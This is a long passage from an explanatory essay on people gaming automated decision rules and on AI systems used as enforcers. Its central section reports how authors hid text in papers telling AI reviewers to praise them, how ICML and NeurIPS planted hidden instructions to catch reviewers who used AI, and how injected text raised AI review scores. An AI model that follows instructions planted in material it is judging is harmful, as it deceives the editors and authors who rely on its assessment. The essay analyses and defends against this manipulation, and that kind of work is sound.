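Few enforcers can pay people to game a rule in order to measure how hard it is. Surveys are cheaper but less accurate. When Björkegren and colleagues used hypothetical questions to estimate the difficulty, calls appeared only 1.4 times as hard to fake as texts, instead of about 14 times. Their model still predicts that a rule based on the survey estimates would have achieved about 80% of the possible improvement in guessing income, but no improvement in guessing intelligence. In the 2020 simulations, a rule that assumed gaming was twice as hard as it really was still did far better than a standard rule that ignored gaming. Rough estimates may therefore be useful if they identify which features are much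 easier to fake than others.

### When AI makes faking cheaper

The researchers in Kenya measured how hard it was to fake different kinds of phone use before ordinary people had AI agents that could operate a phone for them. Such tools could change how hard each kind is to fake and which kinds are hardest. In the invented example, suppose a tool makes calls as easy to fake as texts. The skilled applicant's unearned advantage becomes 25 points under either rule, so the adjusted rule no longer helps and is now worse than the standard rule at predicting honest people's repayment.

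A tool that everyone could use equally well might instead reduce the damage by narrowing differences in skill. But some people will get such tools before others. As the tools improve, enforcers would have to measure again how hard each feature is to manipulate, and favour features that software cannot produce alone. One possibility is records held by an independent party, although that party might also be bribed or deceived.

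### Fairness of random inspections

When an agency cannot inspect everyone, it may inspect only one of two vendors who sell the same illegal fish, which can seem unfair. A predictable schedule makes this worse by letting vendors in some markets know that they are safe. Random selection gives everyone the same chance of a visit and leaves officials less room to spare their friends.

This defence works only if checks are random and fines depend on evidence. It is also weaker when the check is a burden. Looking in a vendor's cooler takes little time, whereas a corporation may spend days on a tax audit. Randomising the rule itself is even harder to defend. Björkegren and colleagues rejected that option because people would no longer know how the enforcer was judging them.

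### Features that poor people cannot change

A feature may be hard to fake because changing it costs money, so poor people may be unable to change it while richer people can still buy a better score. But the adjusted rule reduces one kind of unfairness, because it gives less weight to features that skilled fakers can easily use to overtake honest people. In Kenya, people who described themselves as good with technology found faking about 9% easier.

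But the method aims for accuracy, which can favour the rich. If good borrowers find a behaviour easier to fake than bad borrowers do, faking it becomes a sign of a good borrower, and the method tends to give that behaviour more weight. A poor applicant who could repay a loan but cannot afford the extra calls would lose out. The model also assumes that changing a behaviour never makes someone a better borrower, so it gives no extra weight to behaviours that would let poor people earn a better score honestly.

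An enforcer could measure how hard each feature is for poor people to change, and leave out features that mainly separate people by wealth. It could also count the effort people put into faking against the rule. The 2020 version of the method includes an optional term for this, but the rules the researchers tested in Kenya aimed only to reduce prediction error.

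## Hidden text and AI use in scientific peer review

In Kenya, people could game a lender's formula only by changing how they used their phones. When a language model makes the judgment, people can also try to give it instructions. In 2025, some scientists did this by hiding text for AI in their papers. The next year, two large conferences also hid text in papers, to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules.

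### Why reviewers turned to AI

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it usually asks independent experts to judge the work, a process called peer review. Reviewers are rarely paid, and many are early-career researchers who already have too much to do, as Verma (2026) explains in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

The reviewing load has grown quickly in computer science, where a conference paper can count for as much as a journal article. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. To find enough reviewers, ICML requires some authors, whom it calls reciprocal reviewers, to review other people's papers.

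A language model can write a plausible review in minutes. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several computer science conferences. Publishers disagree about whether to allow this. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals, of which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Journals that ban it worry about confidentiality, since the papers are unpublished, and about errors for which no person takes responsibility.

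### Hidden requests for praise

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that authors had posted papers online with hidden text asking any AI that read them for a favourable review. People would not notice the text, but software would read it, which is the reverse of algospeak.

Lin found 18 such papers. The true number is probably higher, because authors could include the text during review and remove it before posting a public version.

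One author planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who were breaking the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence, because a trap only has to reveal that a reviewer used AI, while the text in all 18 papers contained instructions that would help the authors. Several papers contained nearly identical text, which suggests that authors copied it from one another, perhaps without much thought.

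The same month, ICML ruled that hiding text to get a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares it to bribery. Offering a reviewer a bribe is wrong even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it, and a ban on AI reviewing does not excuse an author who tries to influence an AI reviewer. ICML had found a handful of cases among papers it had already accepted. It reported the authors to its oversight committee but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and people had probably arranged their travel.

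The rules for 2026 were stricter. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference can reject everything a paper's authors have submitted if that paper contains hidden text, even if some of the authors did not know about it.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found hidden text in an early online version of a biomechanics paper. The text was missing from the version the journal published, but the publisher still retracted the paper.

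### Instructions and evidence in the same stream

When a reviewer asks a language model to assess a paper, the model receives the request and the paper as one stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably separates the reviewer's instructions from the paper's contents, so the model may follow instructions that the author put in the paper. A human reviewer who found a note asking for praise would know that it came from someone with an interest in the result.

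The same weakness affects any AI system that judges documents written by the people it is judging. Techdirt describes a litigant who hid instructions for AI in court filings in 2026. When lawyers tested models on such text, some models detected and reported it, but others did not.

In an experiment Lin cites, inserted text raised the average score AI reviewers gave from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden requests for praise made no difference when the user had explicitly asked the model for criticism. Both results come from models that are now old.

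Journals can look for hidden text by comparing what software extracts from a file with what a reader sees on the page. This would not stop authors from writing visible text to suit an AI reviewer. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) found that superficial changes to the wording of a paper's abstract could raise AI reviewers' scores, although the science stayed the same.

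### How ICML caught reviewers using AI

ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned it. Policy B let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' account (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), reports that everyone assigned to Policy A had either chosen it or agreed to follow either policy.

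For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They hid an instruction in the paper for any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the paper to a model and pasted in the answer, the phrases would usually appear in the review. Software searched for them, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

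The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers. The organisers deleted those reviews and dismissed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers who had submitted their own papers, and ICML rejected 497 of those papers, about 2% of all submissions.

An honest reviewer is extremely unlikely to write both phrases by coincidence. If every honest review contained ten of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that a review contained both phrases drawn for its paper would be about 3 in a billion. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews written under Policy A, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 6,000. The organisers calculated a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the actual reviews.

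Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, point out that this kind of guarantee does not depend on how people write. A detector that looks for typical AI style may repeatedly accuse the same honest person who happens to write that way. The ICML organisers drew their phrases at random, so no honest style was more likely than another to match.

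The 0.0001 figure accounts only for matches that occur by coincidence. A match is strong evidence that someone gave the paper to a model, but it does not show that the review was bad or that the reviewer meant to deceive anyone. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not assess either.

### Reviewers the check missed

The organisers admit that the check is easy to avoid, particularly since the method was public for almost the whole review period. It may catch only reviewers who paste in a model's answer without changing it. Even then it can fail, because models sometimes ignore the hidden instruction, though in tests shortly before the submission deadline most models followed it more than 80% of the time.

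After the conference made its decisions, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of reviewers, excluding those the check had caught. Of the 732 who said they had worked under Policy A, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. The check had flagged about 1.5% of Policy A reviews. The figures are not directly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts reviews, and the survey covered only volunteers. Many reviewers had also used AI only to understand a paper or polish their writing, which the check was unlikely to detect. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most people who broke the rule were not caught.

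Reviewers who escaped detection had not necessarily done less harm than those who were caught. A reviewer could avoid detection by letting a model judge the paper and rewording its answer, while one who read the paper carefully but pasted in a model's summary could lose a submission.

It is also unclear how much harm the ban prevented. In a randomised experiment, the organisers moved 10% of the papers whose authors accepted Policy B to Policy A. They accepted 27.0% of the papers they moved and 26.5% of those they left under Policy B, and the average scores were almost identical. The result does not show that AI reviewing is harmless, since many reviewers broke each policy and Policy B banned the more serious uses too. The ban also had a purpose that acceptance rates cannot measure. Authors had required Policy A for 29.4% of papers, and some of them may not have wanted anyone to give their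 unpublished work to an AI system.

### Objections at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, hid text in papers later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the conference banned reviewers from uploading papers to AI chatbots but let them use chatbots for background research.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Auer had seen the hidden text after converting a paper to another file format, wrongly assumed the authors had planted it, and recommended rejection. Auer withdrew the recommendation only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about the check online. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake and never discovered it.

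This was predictable, because ICML used a method that it forbids authors to use. Its rules allow hidden text when the purpose is to detect AI use, but a reviewer who finds the text may not be able to tell who put it there. ICML's organisers could calculate the chance that their software would wrongly flag a review, but not the chance that a reviewer would wrongly blame an author.

The NeurIPS organisers replied that they could not discuss the hidden text in detail without making it less effective. They told reviewers who had noticed it not to penalise the papers, but that helped only if the reviewer asked. A general notice that some papers contained text from the organisers would have protected more authors, but it would also have warned reviewers who planned to cheat. ICML's method was public almost throughout, and it still caught hundreds of people.

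Nihar Shah, who led the ICML check and shared the method with NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of careless AI-generated reviews. NeurIPS does not appear to have published a count of the reviewers it caught. The NeurIPS phrases quoted in The Transmitter are ordinary academic expressions that an honest reviewer might well use. A match at NeurIPS would therefore be weaker evidence than one at ICML, unless NeurIPS drew its phrases at random from a large set and required more than one to match.

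Both checks also depend on the weakness that dishonest authors exploit. Training models to ignore instructions inside documents will make it harder for authors to influence AI reviewers, but also harder for conferences to catch people who use AI to write reviews. Some reviewers in the ICML survey already called the check obsolete for this reason.

### Penalties for co-authors

When ICML rejected a paper because one author had broken the reviewing rules, the co-authors lost their submission too. If each of the 497 rejected papers had four authors, including one flagged reviewer, nearly 1,500 places on the author lists would have belonged to people the check had not flagged. For a doctoral student, the rejected paper might be the main result of a year's work.

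NeurIPS has similar rules. In its datasets and evaluations track, it bans reviewers from using AI at all and may reject a reviewer's own submissions for serious violations. In the main track, if a reviewer is late, the reviewer's co-authors temporarily lose access to the reviews of their shared paper.

Conferences have few other ways to discipline unpaid reviewers, and the threat of a shared penalty gives co-authors a reason to remind each other of the rules. NeurIPS (2026) tells each paper's authors which of them are reviewers. But its handbook forbids reviewers to discuss their assigned papers with outsiders, so co-authors can urge a colleague to follow the rules but cannot check the reviews they could be penalised for.

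Some respondents to the ICML survey suggested banning offenders from submitting papers for several years. This would mainly affect the offender, because it would spare colleagues who had already finished their work. But it would deter people less if they cared more about the paper under review than about later ones.

### Detectors that look at writing style

Conferences can instead use general AI-text detectors, which estimate from the writing itself whether a model produced it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five such detectors in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took human reviews from 2017 or earlier, before modern language models, and had newer models polish some and write new ones from scratch. The table gives results for two commercial detectors and the best of the three free ones.

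| Detector | AI-written reviews caught | AI-polished human reviews called AI | Unaided human reviews called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.3% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 95.8% | 3.4% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 70% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The commercial detectors are good at recognising reviews that a model wrote entirely. Pangram flagged 92.8% of AI-written reviews as at least partly AI even after the researchers reworded them to avoid detection, so it is harder to evade than ICML's phrases. The results for unaided human reviews may be too favourable, because those reviews are old and the companies could have trained their detectors on them.

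The main problem is reviews that people write themselves and then polish with AI, which many conferences allow. NeurIPS received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If reviewers had polished 20,000 of them with AI, Pangram's error rate would mean 620 false accusations. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that a newer detector flagged no unaided human reviews and caught close to 100% of AI-written ones, but the detector often labelled polished reviews as AI.

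These errors matter less under a complete ban, because polishing breaks the rule too. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of ICML reviews, and it classified only 52.2% of the reviews for Policy A papers as human-written. This suggests that even the survey may have understated how many people broke the ban, though a Pangram result would be poor evidence against any one reviewer.

### Rejecting papers on a detector's score

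NeurIPS used Pangram to penalise authors in 2026, in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The rules required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and use AI only for changes such as copy-editing. NeurIPS (2026) reports that it rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions to the track, and asked authors to prove that another 123 had followed the rule.

Pangram divides a paper into short passages and calculates the share it classifies as AI-generated. The organisers rejected a paper outright if this share was at least 90%. They used a cutoff of 80% if they had other grounds for suspicion, such as an author with another rejected paper. The cutoff was 50% for authors who had declared no AI use.

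These cutoffs protect authors better than the error rate for a single review might suggest. Suppose a polished paper has ten passages and the detector wrongly flags each one 3% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least five is less than 1 in 100,000. But Saha and colleagues warn that the errors may not be independent. If the detector mistakes one passage for AI writing because of the author's style, it may make the same mistake throughout the paper.

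The organisers first tested Pangram themselves. It flagged none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, all written before ChatGPT was released. It also flagged no passage that a model had edited in a permitted way, but that test used only ten short samples.

The 50% cutoff is the hardest to defend. A stricter cutoff for an author who declared no AI use makes sense if the detector is right and the author lied, but if the detector is wrong, the author faces that stricter cutoff for telling the truth.

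The 178 authors or groups of authors could not normally appeal. The other 123 had to supply a version history showing that they had developed the paper's substance without AI and checked any edits a model had made. An honest author who had not kept old drafts would have struggled to do this, like the Australians who were asked for years-old payslips under Robodebt. NeurIPS argued that authors who use AI heavily should keep records so that reviewers don't have to sort responsible use from irresponsible use. That is reasonable for authors who knew they would need the records, but the organisers described the demand for an audit trail as a new approach.

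ICLR, a third machine learning conference, gave detectors a smaller role in its 2026 review process. It used them to flag suspicious papers and reviews, then asked senior reviewers to look for concrete faults such as invented references or false claims. It said it would act against a paper only if they found such faults. Under this approach, reviewers would risk a penalty for submitting false claims, whether or not a model had written them, but would risk little by using AI carefully.

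## What an AI enforcer can judge and what power it should have

ICLR used software to pick out suspicious papers and left the verdict to people. Other proposals would give machines more of the judgment.

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Communications of the ACM, 2016), Amitai and Oren Etzioni called for "AI guardians" to watch other AI systems. They argued that a system which keeps learning after its release can drift from its programmers' instructions without anyone noticing. A self-driving car, for example, might learn to speed by copying human drivers. Most of their guardians would only investigate, audit or monitor. In their example of an enforcer, a military contractor's computers are repeatedly hacked. The enforcer first warns the contractor to improve its defences. It alerts the contractor's clients or suspends the contractor's clearance only if the contractor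 ignores the warnings.

The Etzionis wanted every guardian to have an off switch and people to have the final say. But they gave it to the people who build and use the systems, so a guardian would answer to its owner rather than to the people it judges.

Casey and Niblett make a more ambitious prediction in *The Death of Rules and Standards*. They expect lawmakers to set broad goals and machines to turn each goal into a specific command for every situation, which they call a micro-directive. For example, a screen in the car might allow fifty-five on a dry, empty road and thirty in fog, replacing a fixed speed limit or a duty to drive reasonably. The instruction would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the circumstances as a standard.

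This works best for measurable goals. A government can count road deaths and adjust the commands. Nobody has a similar count for harassment or abusive tax avoidance, so a machine that enforces rules against them has to interpret words.

### When letter and purpose conflict

Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A blind customer with a well-trained guide dog breaks the rule as written but does not defeat its purpose. A customer with a squawking parrot follows the rule but disturbs everyone else. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, put cases like these to 115 people and to 240 runs of each of four language models. Some of the people and runs were given published cases. Others were given new cases written after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers to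 those.

Even in the new cases, the models weighed both letter and purpose, as people did. In a follow-up with four newer, cheaper models, the letter had about twice as much effect as the purpose. When Nunes and colleagues varied the models' instructions and reversed the rating scale, the models' average ratings still followed people's closely, with a median correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match.

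Individual models could differ a lot on the hard cases. In another experiment, which asked for a yes or no, Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 89% to 98% of the cases that broke only the letter of the rule, depending on whether the prompt told it to hurry or reflect. Gemini Pro found one in 54% to 70%. The choice of model could therefore decide whether someone like the guide-dog owner is found to have broken the rule. The answers of models from mid-2026 mostly stayed the same however much they reasoned first.

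The researchers told the models what each rule was for, so the results are good evidence that a model can use a purpose it has been given. They are weaker evidence that it can work out the purpose of a real rule, which may have several purposes or a disputed one.

Models also seem to respond less than people to features of a case that the rules leave out. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges had done the opposite. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner said that AI models made no mistakes when applying complex rules about which state's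 law governs a case, while human judges made some.

Posner doubts that this makes the models better judges, because law students apply rules just as rigidly. Ignoring sympathy helps an enforcer treat people equally. But an enforcer that looks only at the formal rules may dismiss a good excuse that nobody foresaw, which was Citron's objection to automating standards.

### Same question, different answer

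An enforcer should reach the same verdict when someone rewords the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting from the bench* with 138 invented insurance disputes, such as whether a car's satnav counts as an "accessory". They asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways, for example by reversing the order of "yes or no" or by asking whether the person was *not* covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict every time.

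Some of the wordings contained double negatives that would confuse people too. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same verdict for at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the disputes. Purushothama and colleagues warn that someone with a stake in the outcome could keep rewording the question until the model gave the answer they wanted.

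The researchers also compared the models with about 30 human answers per dispute. GPT-4 did best, predicting the majority's view 83% of the time after they had used the human answers to set its cutoff. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one dispute, a bathtub full of paint leaked and damaged a house insured against a sudden "flow of water". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

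A model can give different answers even to an identical question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) put 500 hard questions from real cases to leading models and found that they sometimes named one party as the winner and sometimes the other, even on settings meant to remove randomness. If a model reaches its usual verdict 90% of the time, two people who did the same thing will get different verdicts 18% of the time.

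These models are all old now, but newer ones have a related problem when they enforce a long written policy. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 conversations, using a policy of 57 rules for how AI assistants should behave. Each model judged the conversations against the full policy and then against one rule at a time. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the full policy.

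For each model, between 65% and 79% of the rules produced significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and the model was nearly always more lenient when it was given the full policy. The overall verdicts conflicted for roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when there were only two rules, and for 40% to 80% when there were all 57. Having the models check the policy rule by rule reduced the conflict for three of them and increased it for two. Extra training and more clearly written rules both helped.

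The stricter verdicts may be wrong. Suppose a model that checks one rule at a time wrongly finds a violation in 2% of its checks, and its errors are independent. After checking 57 rules, it would flag about 68% of harmless conversations. Liao and colleagues tested judgments about AI assistants rather than people's posts, but a platform with a long policy faces the same choice between checking its rules together or separately. The platform would need to test both methods on cases that people have already decided.

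People can also mislead a language model through the material they give it to judge, as some researchers tried to do by hiding text in their papers.

### The dispute over judgment by purpose

An enforcer that considers a rule's purpose can stop schemes that nobody foresaw, as courts do when they apply purpose tests to tax avoidance. It can also let a guide dog in despite a no-dogs rule. The main objections concern whether people can know in advance what is allowed, whether they are treated equally, and how much power the enforcer's owner has.

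In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) argue that micro-directives would replace law with management. People can plan their lives around general rules that are public and stable. A driver who learns the permitted speed only from a screen can obey it but has no rule to plan around. Officials also can't justify the command, because it came from a pattern in data rather than a reason they acted on. Endicott and Yeung accept that general rules are partly arbitrary, since any line treats some similar cases differently, and would allow personalised commands in limited areas.

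Judging purpose after the fact gives people even less notice than a micro-directive, which reaches the driver before they act. Someone who reads a platform's rules and stays within them gets no such warning before losing an account for defeating the rules' purpose.

Unstable verdicts threaten equal treatment, but uniform ones can also cause problems. Nunes and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model varied less than answers from different people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 law exam answers. Where the regulations did not settle how to read a question, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while the models overwhelmingly adopted the reading favored by the majority of examiners. A candidate with the minority reading might convince one examiner in three but hardly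 any of the models.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) traces a similar problem to the question itself, because asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a contested word assumes that the word has one correct meaning. If several models, or several wordings of the question, produce different verdicts, the case is probably unclear and the enforcer should send it to a person. Agreement is weaker evidence that a case is clear, since the models in the Thai study agreed on questions that divided the experts.

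The enforcer's owner also decides how to describe a rule's purpose, and can change that description without telling anyone. Chance and Chang's test of Google's moderation model showed that one added statement can shift a model's judgments of many posts at once. A platform can limit this power by publishing the text its model applies, with dated changes and examples of how the model decides borderline cases.

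Owners may also have little reason to relax demands that are too strict. In *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos model institutions that can set a moderate or a harsh standard. Qualified people can do extra work to meet the harsh one. Once all qualified people do this and unqualified people only fake, a harsh institution earns exactly as much as a moderate one, even if both detect every fake. Outcomes that were bad for users generally became more common when there were fewer institutions, though not always. This may matter for large platforms and tax authorities, which have few competitors or none.

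An enforcer could keep much of the benefit of judging by purpose if it did so only to excuse people. The guide dog's owner would not be penalized, because the visit did no harm. The parrot's owner would not be penalized either, but the restaurant could change its sign to "no noisy animals" and enforce the new rule from then on. But the first people to exploit each loophole would go unpunished. Platforms can usually tolerate that, while tax authorities often can't, because a single scheme may cost them millions. When tax authorities use a law's purpose against someone, they have to defend their view of that purpose in court.

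### How far explanations help cheats

People need to know why an enforcer acted before they can correct a mistake, but the same information can help others cheat. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe a contest in which people change what an algorithm measures and its owner changes the algorithm in response. They show that the law already encourages some of these moves and discourages others, often without a clear aim.

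Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), argue that owners of algorithms exaggerate the danger of disclosing how they work. They say the danger depends on how closely a proxy is tied to what the decision is about, how easily people can change the proxy, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. A drug seller who learns that one word triggers a filter can drop the word the same day, but a borrower who learns that missed payments lower a credit score can raise the score mainly by paying on time, which is what the lender wants.

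*Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*, by Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, simulates a bank that tells rejected applicants about its cutoff with varying precision. When the information was vague, some people overestimated the cutoff and gave up, while others faked too little to pass. When it was precise, people just below the cutoff faked exactly enough to pass, so more unqualified applicants got loans. Effective detection of faking largely removed this risk.

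The costs in the simulation show why. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a loan is worth 1 to the applicant. An applicant whose score is 0.2 too low can make up the difference by improving, at a cost of 0.6, or by faking, at a cost of 0.3. An applicant caught faking loses the loan and another 4.5. If the bank catches fakes of this size less than 1% of the time, faking leaves the applicant about 0.66 better off, compared with 0.4 for improving. If the bank catches one in five, faking loses 0.4 on average, so the applicant does better to use the explanation to become a better borrower.

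An enforcer that can check people's claims can therefore risk explaining more, and it can choose what to explain. If it tells someone "we restricted your account because this post offered pills for sale", an innocent person has something to dispute and a seller learns little new. Publishing the exact score at which the system acts would help the seller much more.

The explanation should rest on facts that someone can check, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable. Posner points out that the reasons an AI judge gives may not be what produced its decision. Nunes and colleagues found that models, in a small sample of their written reasoning, mostly discussed a rule's wording, even in cases that violated only its purpose.

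### A graduated design

The evidence suggests using AI enforcers to gather and sort information while limiting what they can do alone. One such design has four steps.

1. When conduct matches a rule, the enforcer asks the person about it. The message names the rule, shows the conduct and gives a reasonable time to answer. The match alone never leads to a penalty.
2. The enforcer checks the answer and weighs it against the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. A language model can ask for missing details and close the case if the conduct appears harmless.
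3. In the meantime, the enforcer may automatically take only measures that it can fully reverse. These end on a fixed date unless a person renews them.
4. A person who has seen the evidence and the answer decides on any penalty and gives reasons. Someone else hears the appeal. If the appeal reveals a general mistake, the enforcer reopens similar cases.

Under this design, the Etzionis' enforcer would need a person's approval before it suspended a contractor's clearance.

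Whether a penalty is reversible depends on who it affects. Hiding a hobbyist's posts from search for a week does little lasting harm. Withholding a week's benefit from someone who then can't pay the rent may do harm that paying them later won't undo, so a human should approve it first.

### One ambiguous account

Suppose a platform bans drug sales, and its software finds a coded word for a drug in an account's posts. The account's owner may be a seller, a film narrator or someone who runs a recovery group. Suppose also that 100 of every 1,000 accounts that use the word sell drugs.

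The platform's staff rate the harm of each kind of mistake in points. Banning a harmless account is rated 100, because its owner loses friends, an audience and perhaps income. Leaving a seller's account open is rated 300. Hiding a harmless account from search for a week is rated 1, while leaving a seller searchable for that week is rated 20.

At first, there is a 10% chance that the account belongs to a seller. Leaving it searchable for the week does an expected 2 points of harm (10% of 20), and hiding it does 0.9 (90% of 1), so the software hides it and asks the owner about the posts. Suppose 60% of harmless owners can give an explanation that the platform can confirm, for instance through a charity that knows the recovery group, and 5% of sellers can fake one. The table shows how each new piece of information changes the case for a ban.

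| What the platform knows | Chance that the account sells drugs | Expected cost of a ban | Expected cost of leaving it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses the coded word | 10% | 90 | 30 |
| The owner gave an explanation that the platform confirmed | 0.9% | 99 | 3 |
| The owner gave no explanation that the platform could confirm | 21% | 79 | 63 |
| There is no confirmed explanation, and a reviewer found prices and offers to sell | 95% | 5 | 285 |

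The last row assumes that a reviewer would find such offers on 70% of the sellers' accounts and 1% of the harmless ones.

If the platform confirms the explanation, it should make the account searchable again at once. If the owner does not answer, suspicion doubles, but a ban still does more harm than leaving the account open, because most people who fail to explain themselves are harmless. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS treated silence as enough to establish a debt or fraud.

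Across all 1,000 accounts, the graduated process would ban about 67 sellers and 4 harmless users, and 33 sellers would escape. Counting the temporary restrictions, its mistakes would total about 11,300 points, compared with 30,000 for doing nothing and 90,000 for banning every account. These totals depend on invented numbers, but the ranking would stay the same even if those numbers changed by fairly large amounts.

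A platform should not choose a penalty only by comparing the expected harm of each option. With these figures, a ban becomes the less harmful option once the chance of guilt passes 25%, but banning accounts at 26% would be wrong nearly three quarters of the time. The platform also needs a minimum standard of proof, such as clear evidence of an offer to sell.

The enforcer's decisions also depend on whose losses it counts. A platform that counted only its own might ban almost everyone, for the same reason that banks refuse customers who bring in little profit. A regulator or an independent board could decide how to weigh the losses, or at least require the platform to publish its weights.

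### Legal duties to give reasons and human review

Several laws already require parts of this design. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

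In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a company cannot always avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee make the final decision. In 2025 the court held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh that claim against the person's rights.

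Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, suspends an account or reduces a post's visibility must normally explain why and disclose any use of automation. This covers the shadowbanning that TikTok creators could only guess was happening. All but the smallest platforms must also accept complaints about a decision for at least six months, and they may not use automation alone to resolve them.

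Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than EU law does, but it keeps people's rights to be told about a significant decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as purely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. The United States has no general equivalent for private companies. Its Constitution requires government agencies to give notice and some form of hearing when they take away a person's property or benefits, and federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit.

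### Delay and reviewers who approve everything

Asking a seller questions first gives them time to move customers elsewhere or delete evidence. The platform can reduce this risk by saving the posts and hiding the account when it sends the question. In an emergency, such as a threat of violence, software may have to restrict an account completely and ask questions afterwards. A person should then review the restriction within hours.

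Review also takes a lot of time. In the example, 455 of the 1,000 accounts would reach a reviewer, which would take about 76 hours at ten minutes each. That workload gives platforms a reason to demand less of reviewers, or to let software close more cases on weak evidence. Answers may also become less useful, because AI can write a plausible excuse in seconds. If sellers could fake a confirmed explanation as often as harmless owners could give a real one, the question wouldn't help the platform tell them apart. The enforcer should therefore give weight to records or witnesses it can check, while allowing for honest people who have neither.

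The most serious objection is that reviewers may approve whatever the software suggests because they are tired, short of time, or afraid of being blamed for releasing a guilty person. Posner would want a person to decide even a case that could go either way, so that others could argue with the decision, but a reviewer who approves everything gives them nothing to argue with.

Appeals alone would not expose such a reviewer. Suppose reviewers approve 1,000 bans, 200 of them wrongly, and only one in twenty of the wrongly banned people appeals. Even if all ten appeals succeed, the platform can report that it overturned 1% of its bans, although 20% were mistakes.

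The platform could measure the real error rate by sending a random sample of closed cases to independent reviewers who do not know the first decision. It could also mix accounts it knows to be harmless into each reviewer's queue. A reviewer who approved bans for nearly all of them would not be checking. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the software's suggestion, which would make the suggestion harder to copy. These checks cost money, so a platform is unlikely to do them thoroughly unless a regulator requires them or wrongful bans cost the platform money.
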